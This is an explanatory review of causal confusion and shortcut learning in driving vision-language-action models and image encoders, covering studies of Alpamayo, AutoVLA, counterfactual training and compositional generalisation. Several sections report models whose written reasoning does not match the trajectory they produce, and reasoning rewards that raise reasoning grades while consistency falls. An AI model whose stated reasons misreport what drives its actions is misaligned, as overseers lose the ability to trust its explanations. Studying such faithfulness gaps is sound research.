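Most driving models learn by imitation. Developers record what a human driver saw and did, then train the model to predict the driver's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe how this can go wrong when the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings because it stays on while the driver brakes. On the road, a model that learned this cue brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the model brakes. A model trained on the same images with the dashboard masked drives well.

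This is causal confusion, in which the model mistakes something correlated with the driver's action for its cause. Such a shortcut does more harm once the model is driving, because the model's own actions then determine part of its input. In the recordings, the previous moment influences both the dashboard light and the driver's next action, but switching on the light by hand would not make a driver brake. Imitation teaches the model $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of action $A$ given input $X$, but driving safely requires $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability that the driver would take action $A$ if someone set the input to $X$ by hand.

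More information can make a model drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one model received the car's past positions and another didn't. The model that received them predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of this problem, in which a model uses its history to infer the previous action and then repeats it.

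De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can drive with any combination of inputs switched off:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\ G])$$

$G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep. Test drives or an expert's answers then show which combination works. This method requires inputs already separated into factors such as "pedestrian" and "dashboard light", which raw camera images don't provide. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked to train the model to focus on the relevant parts of the image.

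### Planning from speed and navigation

Written reasoning seemed to offer another remedy, since a model that has to describe the pedestrian before it plans might make a plan that depends on the pedestrian. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with about 50,000 driving samples that kept the images, the car's speed and past movement, the navigation goal and the reasoning separate. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other models, leaving different parts out of the samples.

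Removing the information about speed, past movement and navigation greatly lowered planning scores, but removing the reasoning made little difference. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full version. Reinforcement learning did not fix this disconnect. Song and colleagues propose that training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the plan comes mostly from the other text inputs. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

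As in the mirage experiments, this shows that a model can score well from the text inputs alone, not that a model with cameras ignores the images. Speed also matters to the decision, since a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop within half a second. A large drop when the model loses this information is therefore partly to be expected, even from a good driver.

Song and colleagues also propose testing for shortcut learning by slightly changing the stated speed or past positions and checking for a large drop in planning quality. The test works only if the change is too small to alter the correct trajectory.

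### Training on the causes of each decision

NVIDIA developed Alpamayo-R1, a driving VLA, partly to connect reasoning more closely to action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier training data for including reasons such as sunny weather or wide roads, which don't explain what the car did. Some labels cited events that hadn't yet happened when the car acted, because the annotators had watched the whole video.

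NVIDIA's replacement is the Chain of Causation dataset, with 700,000 video segments. When humans label a segment, they typically start from a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. They look at the two seconds before that moment and mark the facts that could influence the decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lane), and write a reason using only the facts already marked. They should prefer the most immediate cause, so if the car stops behind another car at a red light, the reason should be the car ahead.

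Models such as GPT-5 labelled much of the data by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded a sample, and scored causal links 132.8% higher than free-form explanations. Its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time, but a grader similar to the models that wrote the labels could still favour mistakes they share.

The table shows the effect on a 0.5-billion-parameter version that also received the planned route. The error is the average distance between the best of six predicted trajectories and the human driver's trajectory over about six seconds.

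| What the model writes before its trajectory | Error, general test set | Error, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Basic manoeuvres, such as "steer left" | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Chain of Causation | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The gain on difficult scenes is almost 13%, but naming the manoeuvre without giving a cause accounts for about half of it. The model left the road in 11% of the 75 simulated scenarios where it controlled the car, compared with 17% for a version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 2 to 3 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance.

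Nor does better driving show that the trajectory depends on the stated cause. For an observation $o$, a reason $r$ and a trajectory $a$, supervised training on the Chain of Causation data maximises

$$\log \pi(r, a \mid o) = \log \pi(r \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid o, r).$$

A model can improve the first term by learning to write good reasons and the second by predicting the trajectory from $o$ alone, so the formula does not require it to use $r$ when predicting the trajectory.

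NVIDIA's experiments with reinforcement learning show that a model's reasoning can improve while its driving becomes less consistent with that reasoning. Rewarding a 0.5-billion-parameter version for good reasoning raised its reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the rate at which its trajectory matched its stated manoeuvre fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that rate to 0.85 and lowered the trajectory error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

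The consistency reward checks only the manoeuvre, so a model that writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian but slows because the road is wet still gets the full reward. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve driving. In their human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better trajectories. Their training method raised faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on trajectory error.

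*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, instead shortens the model's reasoning to two to six codes for intentions, such as preparing to turn right, slowing down and yielding to a hazard. This lowered the average error along the direction of travel from 1.645 to 1.323. A shorter explanation leaves less room for irrelevant detail, but researchers still need to test whether the trajectory depends on the explanation.

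### Counterfactual reasoning and stopping

Oh and Lee tested whether training a model to reason about what might have happened helps it identify causes. They combined three collections of dashcam videos, 8,005 videos in total, some with accidents and some without. For each video, a model must choose whether to stop, slow down or keep the same speed.

They fine-tuned five open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in two ways. One version outputs whether there is an accident, whether its own car is involved and what happens, followed by a decision. The other also generates and answers a counterfactual question before the decision, such as what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal. The table shows accuracy for each correct action, without and with counterfactual reasoning. The last column is calculated from the others and the mix of correct actions in the test set, where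 keeping speed is correct for half of the videos.

| Model | Stop | Decelerate | Keep | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2% | 29.2 → 24.9% | 78.0 → 67.2% | 51.4 → 46.4% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5% | 22.8 → 26.2% | 83.2 → 78.8% | 51.6 → 52.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8% | 25.4 → 27.4% | 74.3 → 73.8% | 48.5 → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7% | 38.2 → 36.7% | 59.3 → 45.1% | 44.6 → 43.2% |
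| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0% | 26.7 → 30.0% | 69.7 → 53.8% | 45.8 → 41.9% |

With counterfactual reasoning, every model got better at stopping when it should, by 24 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but worse at keeping its speed when it should. Overall accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for three. A model that always kept its speed would get 50%, so the models had learned little about when to stop. The change looks like a general shift towards caution. On normal driving videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly stopped or slowed down 25% of the time without counterfactual reasoning and 69% with it.

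The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. The difference in stopping was again 24 points with one method and 31 with another. Removing a reward that specifically favoured stopping reduced the 24-point difference to 17.7.

Oh and Lee describe the counterfactual reasoning as a linguistic shortcut that changes the decision. However, the models' answers about whether there is an accident also shifted, and the models give those answers before they write any counterfactual, so the counterfactual text can't have caused that shift. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6% on accident videos and fell from 49.4% to 32.6% on the others. Training or the longer prompt must have made the model more inclined to report accidents in general.

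In another test, Oh and Lee added either hazard text or neutral text to normal videos. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with counterfactuals braked wrongly in 72% of cases with the hazard text and 79% with the neutral text, so words about danger don't explain the wrong braking.

The effect also appeared in trajectories on a separate set of ordinary driving scenes, where training with counterfactuals reduced the share that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways from 8.9% to 3.1%. Driving straight gives a low average error on a dataset of mostly straight driving, so a model could seem to reason better simply because it steers less.

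### Masking the cause of an accident

Oh and Lee also masked parts of the frames before each collision and counted how often the model's decision changed. They separately masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, and part of the background. Selectivity is how often the decision changed when the causal object was masked, minus how often it changed when the irrelevant one was. Each cell gives the result without and then with counterfactual reasoning, both before reinforcement learning.

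| Model | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5 / 49.4% | 46.3 / 49.8% | 47.5 / 50.8% | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 / 45.1% | 36.7 / 40.4% | 38.5 / 41.6% | +0.04 / +0.05 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5 / 38.2% | 41.6 / 37.3% | 45.2 / 36.3% | +0.01 / +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 / 52.4% | 45.7 / 54.6% | 45.8 / 51.9% | 0.00 / −0.02 |
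| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4 / 50.8% | 39.6 / 51.9% | 41.4 / 51.3% | +0.04 / −0.01 |

Selectivity was close to zero everywhere and stayed between −0.06 and +0.02 after reinforcement learning. Counterfactual reasoning did not consistently raise it. People were clearly selective, changing their decisions much more often when the cause was masked than with the other masks.

A masked image looks unnatural, so a model might change its decision because of the mask itself. The irrelevant-object and background masks partly control for this. If the cause mattered to the model, hiding it should have changed decisions more often than those masks did. But a large disturbance from the mask could hide a small effect from the cause. Decisions changed 40 to 50% of the time when only background was masked, which suggests that they are very unstable. Some of the changes may come from random sampling, and running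 the unmasked videos a second time would show how many.

The models' low accuracy is a bigger problem for this test. Without counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped in only 22% of the videos where it should have. If it missed a dangerous car and kept its speed, "keep" is still the right answer once the car is hidden, so a perfectly selective model would not change its answer. The test therefore conflates failing to notice a danger with noticing it and responding to something else. Counting only the videos in which the model stopped correctly would separate the two.

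### Editing the stated reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models built for driving, without training them further. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the same model produce a trajectory from the edited text and the same images.

Any edit might disturb a model, even one that preserves the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each piece of reasoning and subtracted the effect. If $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory from the original text and $\mathcal{D}$ the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of edit $T$ in scene $s$ is

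$$\Delta_T(s) = \mathcal{D}\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - \mathcal{D}\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big).$$

For example, if reversing a decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the trajectory by 0.3 metres, the difference of 0.6 metres is the effect of the meaning.

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. DriveLM has 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV has 349. "Reversed" means a language model rewrote the decision, for instance from nudging left to nudging right. "Negated" means a fixed template contradicted the decision, for instance by stating that the path is clear.

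| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision reversed | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
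| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Both models normally have text in that position, so removing it may disturb them for the same reason that masking an image would.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning and hardly at all to deletion. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to reversed decisions. The two models have the same architecture, but according to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The difference in their responses fits NVIDIA's finding that a consistency reward ties actions more closely to stated decisions, although the comparison covers only two models.

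Manalu and colleagues consider even the 19.5% effect weak, but blanking the cameras is a harsh standard because it removes the road as well as everything on it. Nudging left instead of right within a lane may move the car by only about a metre, and the 19.5% corresponds to an average of 0.64 metres over the whole trajectory. Comparing the edited trajectory with one that carries out the new instruction would be more informative.

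Changing the driving decision only slightly when the stated reason is edited can be the safe response. If the reason is changed to "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, a careful driver should trust the cameras. The edits show how much a model uses its stated reason, but when it ignores that reason, they can't show whether it is reacting to the pedestrian or relying on a shortcut.

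### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning describes what the car does. When AutoVLA's reasoning gave a direction, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The trajectories matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, roughly the rate expected by chance.

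AutoVLA usually does what it states, but editing the statement has little effect on its driving. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to edits but often seems to go the other way. AutoVLA's reasoning and trajectory could agree because both follow the navigation instruction, such as "turn left", so agreement between a reason and an action doesn't show that one caused the other.

The result for the Alpamayo models may be partly an artefact of measuring only the side on which the trajectory ends. Their reasoning often describes a nudge around an obstacle, and NVIDIA's definition of a nudge out of the lane includes returning to the lane. A car could therefore nudge left as stated and finish back in the middle, or to the right if the road bends that way. For AutoVLA, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7 metres apart, which suggests full turns, and an endpoint captures those well.

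### Removing the object a model names

In a separate experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed the object that each model had named as its reason, using an image editor that also erases shadows and reflections. Five annotators rated the edited images 4.6 out of 5 on average for realism and accuracy, so these images should disturb a model much less than a mask does. The test used 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

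The new reasoning never described a removed object as still present. This is better than the mirage results suggest, and it shows that the stated reasons depend on the images. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first nudged right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and don't report how often they occur.

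A model can be right to keep its trajectory when the named object is removed, because that object may be redundant, like either of the two pedestrians in the road. The Chain of Causation rules make this likely in some scenes. For example, if the label names the car ahead at a red light, the model should still stop for the light after that car is removed, so keeping its trajectory passes the test.

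The record of the car's past motion can also reveal an earlier decision. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from the images but kept this record. If the car had already begun slowing for a pedestrian, the record still shows it slowing after the pedestrian is removed. A model that continues to brake might be accounting for the vehicle's limits, or it might be repeating its previous action, as in causal confusion. Testing the model on moments just before the car starts to respond would help distinguish these explanations.

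### Causal answers and planned trajectories

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models answer causal questions with how well they plan. It sorts the visible objects in a scene by their effect on the car. An object is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or direction. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second. Anything else is a distractor. At a junction, for example, a green light is active, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant and a parked car is a distractor.

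The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these distinctions. The results cover ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs of about 8 billion parameters. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model for physical tasks, scored highest at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the driving models scored below the level of guessing, which suggests that they are biased towards certain answers or reply in the wrong format, not only that they lack knowledge.

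Accuracy on the questions had a correlation of −0.1 with trajectory error across the 13 models. UniDrive-VLA planned best, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. Two of the three general models answered well but planned poorly, which may just be because they lacked practice at driving. Without the general models, the correlation is still only about −0.2.

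In a stronger test, a model must give the trajectory it would take if something in the scene were different, such as a light turning red. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres on these questions. Some models kept to their original trajectory, some swerved and some stopped by default. However, only the text described the change, while the cameras still showed the original scene, so a model trained to drive by what it sees might reasonably have ignored the change. The researchers also used synthetic reference trajectories, which they generated with language models and planning tools and checked for collisions and for leaving the road.

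When Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory instructions in one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a clear response from the same model across 349 events, which is much better evidence than a single scene.

Training a model to drive seems to make its causal answers worse. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA, both built on the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 2.3 and 11 points below it, respectively. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, almost 34 points below Cosmos-Reason-2. This score is also worse than guessing, so Alpamayo-1.5 may have partly lost the ability to answer such questions in the required format.

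The driving models also did 6.8 points better on questions about active objects than on those about distractors, while the general models did 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues take this to mean that driving models tend to treat conspicuous objects as causes. The driving models could also show this difference if they tend to answer "yes" and the right answer about a distractor is usually "no".

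All the models in these experiments are small, so the results may not hold for frontier models. This matters less for driving than it would elsewhere, because a car needs decisions quickly and a much larger model would have trouble producing them in time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a decision, 70 of which go to generating about 40 tokens of reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* provides some evidence about a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted the causal graphs on which the benchmark is based. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 usable graphs. About 90% of the corrections changed an object's causal status, and most often they relabeled a supposed cause as a distractor. Chembu and colleagues note that better prompts might have helped. However, the model often listed objects that had no effect on the car even though it had detailed data on every object's position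 and speed as well as the images.

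## What more data, larger models and other architectures can change

When a model does badly at a task, developers usually train a larger one on more data. This may not help if the new data are like the old. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) changed the number and variety of training images separately. They found that variety, rather than number, helped image models recognise new combinations of familiar features.

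### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch to name two features of a single object, such as its colour and shape. Each feature has $n$ possible values, which gives $n^2$ combinations. Each value appears in $k$ combinations during training, and the test uses the remaining $n(n-k)$. With three colours, three digits and $k=2$, a network trains on six combinations and has to recognise the other three. They kept the version that did best on the test combinations, so the results are, if anything, too favourable.

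With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on. On new ones, accuracy at naming handwritten digits fell by about 78 points to about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Using colour as a shortcut would explain this. Each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so a network could use it to rule out the third. This shortcut works for every training combination but rules out the right answer for every new one. Accuracy fell much less for some features, such as orientation in one dataset, where the drop was 3 points.

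Even after training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations, networks were 60 to 80 points less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones. But this experiment used $k=1$, so each colour occurred with only one shape. A network could therefore get both labels right from either feature alone, however many such images it saw. A fairer test used photographs of real objects with $k=2$, and more images still didn't help.

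More combinations did help. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

| Dataset | Combinations in training | Training images | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

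Uselis and colleagues conclude that the transformer did no better, although it was 5 points ahead in one row of the results. The transformers were small and trained from scratch on few images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the large pretrained encoders in VLMs.

Outside such experiments, larger datasets tend to be more varied. Suppose one picture in a billion on the web shows a melted apple. A collection of 400 million pictures then has about a 33% chance of including one, and a collection of 4 billion has about a 98% chance. Many plausible adjective-noun combinations are still rare or missing in LAION-400M, and each added feature multiplies the number of possible combinations.

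### Adding and subtracting features

A network can recognise a combination it has never met if it represents each feature separately. In the simplest case, the vector for an image is a sum:

$$u(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}$$

Say that red contributes (3, 0), blue (1, 0), a square (0, 2) and a circle (0, 5). A network that has seen the other three combinations must then place a blue circle at

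$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{red square} = (1,2) + (3,5) - (3,2) = (1,5),$$

which is exactly what blue and circle contribute. A classifier that reads colour from the first number and shape from the second therefore works on blue circles too.

Uselis and colleagues call this structure linear factorization, and they found that it develops as training covers more of the grid. With less than 10% of the combinations, even probes trained on balanced images could not read the features reliably, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than guessing. Between 25% and 75%, probes could read the features almost perfectly, but the networks got only 60 to 80% of new combinations right. Above 75%, the representations became close to additive and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets. (These three phases describe increasing variety, not stages within one training run.)

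They also proved that a perfectly additive representation needs only $k=2$. With ten colours and ten digits, 20 combinations are enough to recognise the other 80. Each known combination gives one equation, such as "the vector for red plus the vector for the digit 7 equals this vector", so there are $2n$ equations for the $2n$ unknown feature vectors. The proof treats these equations as independent, but they aren't fully independent, because half of them add up to the same total as the other half. The result still holds because the proof also centres each feature's vectors so that they sum to zero. With $k=1$, each colour and each digit appears in only one equation, so their vectors can't be separated.

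However, a network must first learn the additive representation, which required training on most of the grid. Pretraining might supply this representation, so Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, a family of encoders trained on images without captions. They calculated feature vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one feature, but no model came close to that on every feature. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

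They also trained small classifiers on the pretrained features. On the abstract shapes, a classifier using DINOv2 scored 70% on new combinations after training on a quarter of the grid, and 95% after training on 93% of it. With CLIP, the scores were 64% and 84%. Pretraining reduced the need for varied examples but didn't remove it.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that a model must represent features additively and at right angles to one another if it is to generalise to new combinations, and do so stably whichever valid set it trained on. Across current VLMs and DINO encoders, models with more additive representations also recognised more unseen combinations. The proof concerns the worst case, so a model that only has to generalise from typical training sets might need less of this structure.

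Even a perfectly additive representation doesn't solve binding. A model that sums everything in a scene into one vector represents a red square and a blue circle identically to a red circle and a blue square, because with the numbers above both pairs add up to (4, 7). Distinguishing them requires separate vectors for separate objects or a further rule for combining features. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh's later study of two-object scenes suggests that CLIP instead learns each combination of colour and shape more or less separately.

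### Choosing between features that always agree

In the grid experiments, every image had a colour label and a shape label, so the labels always identified which feature each answer was about, but many decisions come without that information.

Suppose every training image shows either a red square, for which the right action is "stop", or a blue circle, for which it is "go". Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and $s$ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A simple model stops when

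$$\alpha c + \beta s > 0.$$

In training, $c$ and $s$ are always equal, so every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\alpha + \beta > 0$ gets every training image right. For a red circle the sum is $\alpha - \beta$, so the model stops if it gives colour more weight and goes if it gives shape more weight. The model may represent the red circle perfectly and name its colour and shape correctly, but its training data can't determine which action is right. Adding more red squares and blue circles or using a larger network doesn't change this.

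How strongly the encoder represents each cue can affect the weights. If it represents colour twice as strongly as shape, its features are $2c$ and $s$. Training a linear classifier on them by gradient descent, starting from zero, gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The sum is then proportional to $4c + s$, so the classifier follows colour when the two cues conflict. Since CLIP's vectors represent colour more clearly and DINOv2's represent shape more clearly, the choice of encoder might influence which cue a VLM follows. This conjecture would be easy to test.

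### What observation can settle

Judea Pearl made the general version of this argument in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). For example, sales data alone can't show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers would change their behaviour.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into the causal hierarchy theorem. For any system of causes, there is another that produces the same probabilities for everything anyone can record without interfering, but responds differently to some intervention. Likewise, counterfactual questions can almost never be answered from the results of interventions alone. "Almost never" here means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

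*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but the information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data do not close this gap. These systems were built as worst cases, though, and a street scene may have a much simpler structure.

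Chalupka and colleagues' example of black bars shows why even completely varied data can fail. A hidden switch produces both the vertical bar and some of the behaviour, while the presence of a horizontal bar in the image itself affects the behaviour. If the switch is on half the time and all four kinds of image are equally common, the probabilities of the behaviour might be as follows.

| Bars in the image | When the image arises naturally | When someone draws the image |
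|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal only | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Drawing a bar does not change the switch, so each figure in the last column is an average over "on" and "off". A network trained on natural images learns the middle column, so its output depends on the vertical bar. Its training data were ideal in terms of the grid, because every combination was present and equally frequent.

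Their causal coarsening theorem limits how many experiments are needed to correct this. In almost all cases, images with the same probability in the middle column also have the same probability in the last column, so one experiment per row is enough, however many images the row contains. The exceptions are exact coincidences. For example, if images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar both had a probability of 50% in the middle column, they would look like one group but need separate experiments.

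How far this applies to a VLM depends on where its labels come from. Chalupka and colleagues point out that standard image datasets already contain causal data in this sense, because annotators look at a picture and then label it. Nothing hidden influences both the picture and the label, so the two columns would be the same. For annotated pictures of wet roads, the 50 images in which pedestrian and wetness disagree are enough, in principle, to identify the right rule. But a driver in a recording may have braked because of a siren the camera didn't pick up, and someone who captions a holiday photograph knows where it was taken. The theoretical limit therefore matters more for driving logs and web captions than for annotated questions.

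Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Researchers can often answer causal questions by combining observations with assumptions, for instance about which variables can affect which. A learning method may implicitly rely on such assumptions, and they may be correct.

### Learning from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that training text isn't purely observational, because scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe what someone changed and what happened next. This text still records the results of interventions, even though the model reads about the experiments instead of performing them.

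One agent was trained only to imitate an expert, who first changed each of five variables in turn and then used the results to maximise one of them. The causal links differed from one episode to the next. Variable D never influenced variable E during training, even indirectly, but was its strongest influence in the test. The agent still discovered this link through its own experiments and used it to get close to the best possible reward. It matched the expert's choices more often than simple rules did, including rules based on correlation.

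In another version, a cue marked the five of ten variables that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only the marked variables, even for sets it had never encountered. This is evidence that agents can use information about relevance, but this agent did not have to work out which variables were relevant.

Another experiment is closer to the example of the red squares and blue circles. The rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. During training, some agents also had to predict an explanation that mentioned only one feature, for example that the object was uniquely square. In a test where a different object stood out in each feature, these agents chose according to the feature mentioned in their explanations.

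Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could do something similar from four worked examples. It could work out by experiment that texture was the relevant feature in a new case, even though the relevant feature in every example was either colour or shape. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results undermine the claim that passive training can never produce causal skills, but they don't carry over directly to a VLM given a single photograph. The agents could act on their surroundings before deciding, and follow-up experiments showed that they needed to. The causal systems were also small and had no loops. A VLM with an image editor could change a photograph and check whether its answer changes. That would show what its answer depends on, but not which answer is correct for the edited photograph. Weng and colleagues'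 count of causal expressions showed that captions rarely supply explanations either.

Reinforcement learning lets a model act and observe the result, but whether this offers a more direct route depends on which variable the model can change. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under intervention, and ordinary supervised learning under association. When developers reward a VLM for correct answers about a fixed set of photographs, however, the model varies only its answers. On the 1,000 wet-road images, braking for wet roads would earn 95% of the possible reward, so the reward would favor the right rule about as much as supervised training does. A simulator that varies the weather independently of the pedestrians would supply the missing information.

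### What robust agents must have learned

Some theorists approach the question from the other end. If a model does behave well when its surroundings change, what must it have learned? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent with policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ on a utility $U$:

$$\delta = E^{\pi^*}[U] - E^{\pi}[U]$$

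They consider changes that set or transform one variable regardless of the values of the others, such as making every road wet, and mixtures of such changes. Their main theorem is that anyone who knew an agent's optimal policy after every such change could reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect $U$. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to $\delta$ for small $\delta$. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

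The proof works by varying the mixture and finding the points where the agent's best decision switches. Those points determine the probabilities in the causal model. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, so it applies to any design, including a very large transformer.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, though. The agent may know which change has occurred, but it has to do well after changes to every variable, including hidden ones. Its decision must not affect the environment that determines the utility. This excludes driving, where braking changes what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. The best policy must also depend on how common different situations are.

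That last condition excludes the wet-road example, because when the pedestrian is plainly visible, "brake if and only if there is a pedestrian" is the best policy in any weather and any city. A model could follow it without knowing that rain wets roads. The theorem becomes relevant when the pedestrian is hidden behind a van and the model has to infer danger from other clues, such as a ball rolling into the road. How strongly a clue indicates danger depends on how it came about, and a driver who moves to a new city needs to know how it came about to adjust. A model can therefore need much less causal knowledge to identify a relevant input it can see than to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

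*General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent can act optimally for immediate results without learning how its actions change the world. A VLM that answers one question about one picture also needs relatively little causal knowledge.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. Training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn causal structure, but Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't generalise in this way, if its training data don't determine that model.

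### Building separation into the model

Other proposals change the model so that it needs less evidence. Object-centric models divide an image among a small number of vectors, often called slots, and aim to give each object its own. In the two-object example, one slot would hold "red" and "square" and another "blue" and "circle", so their features would no longer merge into one sum. This addresses binding directly, but it doesn't determine which slot the model should use when predicting whether to brake. A slot for the wet road would be as available as one for the pedestrian.

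Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, tried to separate an object from its attributes. If every cauliflower in the training pictures is white, a network may treat whiteness as part of what makes something a cauliflower, and fail on a purple one. Their model treats the labels as causes of the image $x$ and looks for the attribute $a$ and object $o$ most likely to have generated it:

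$$(\hat{a}, \hat{o}) = \arg\max_{a,o}\; p\big(x \mid do(A=a, O=o)\big)$$

A penalty during training also discourages the model's representation of an object from varying with its attribute, and the reverse.

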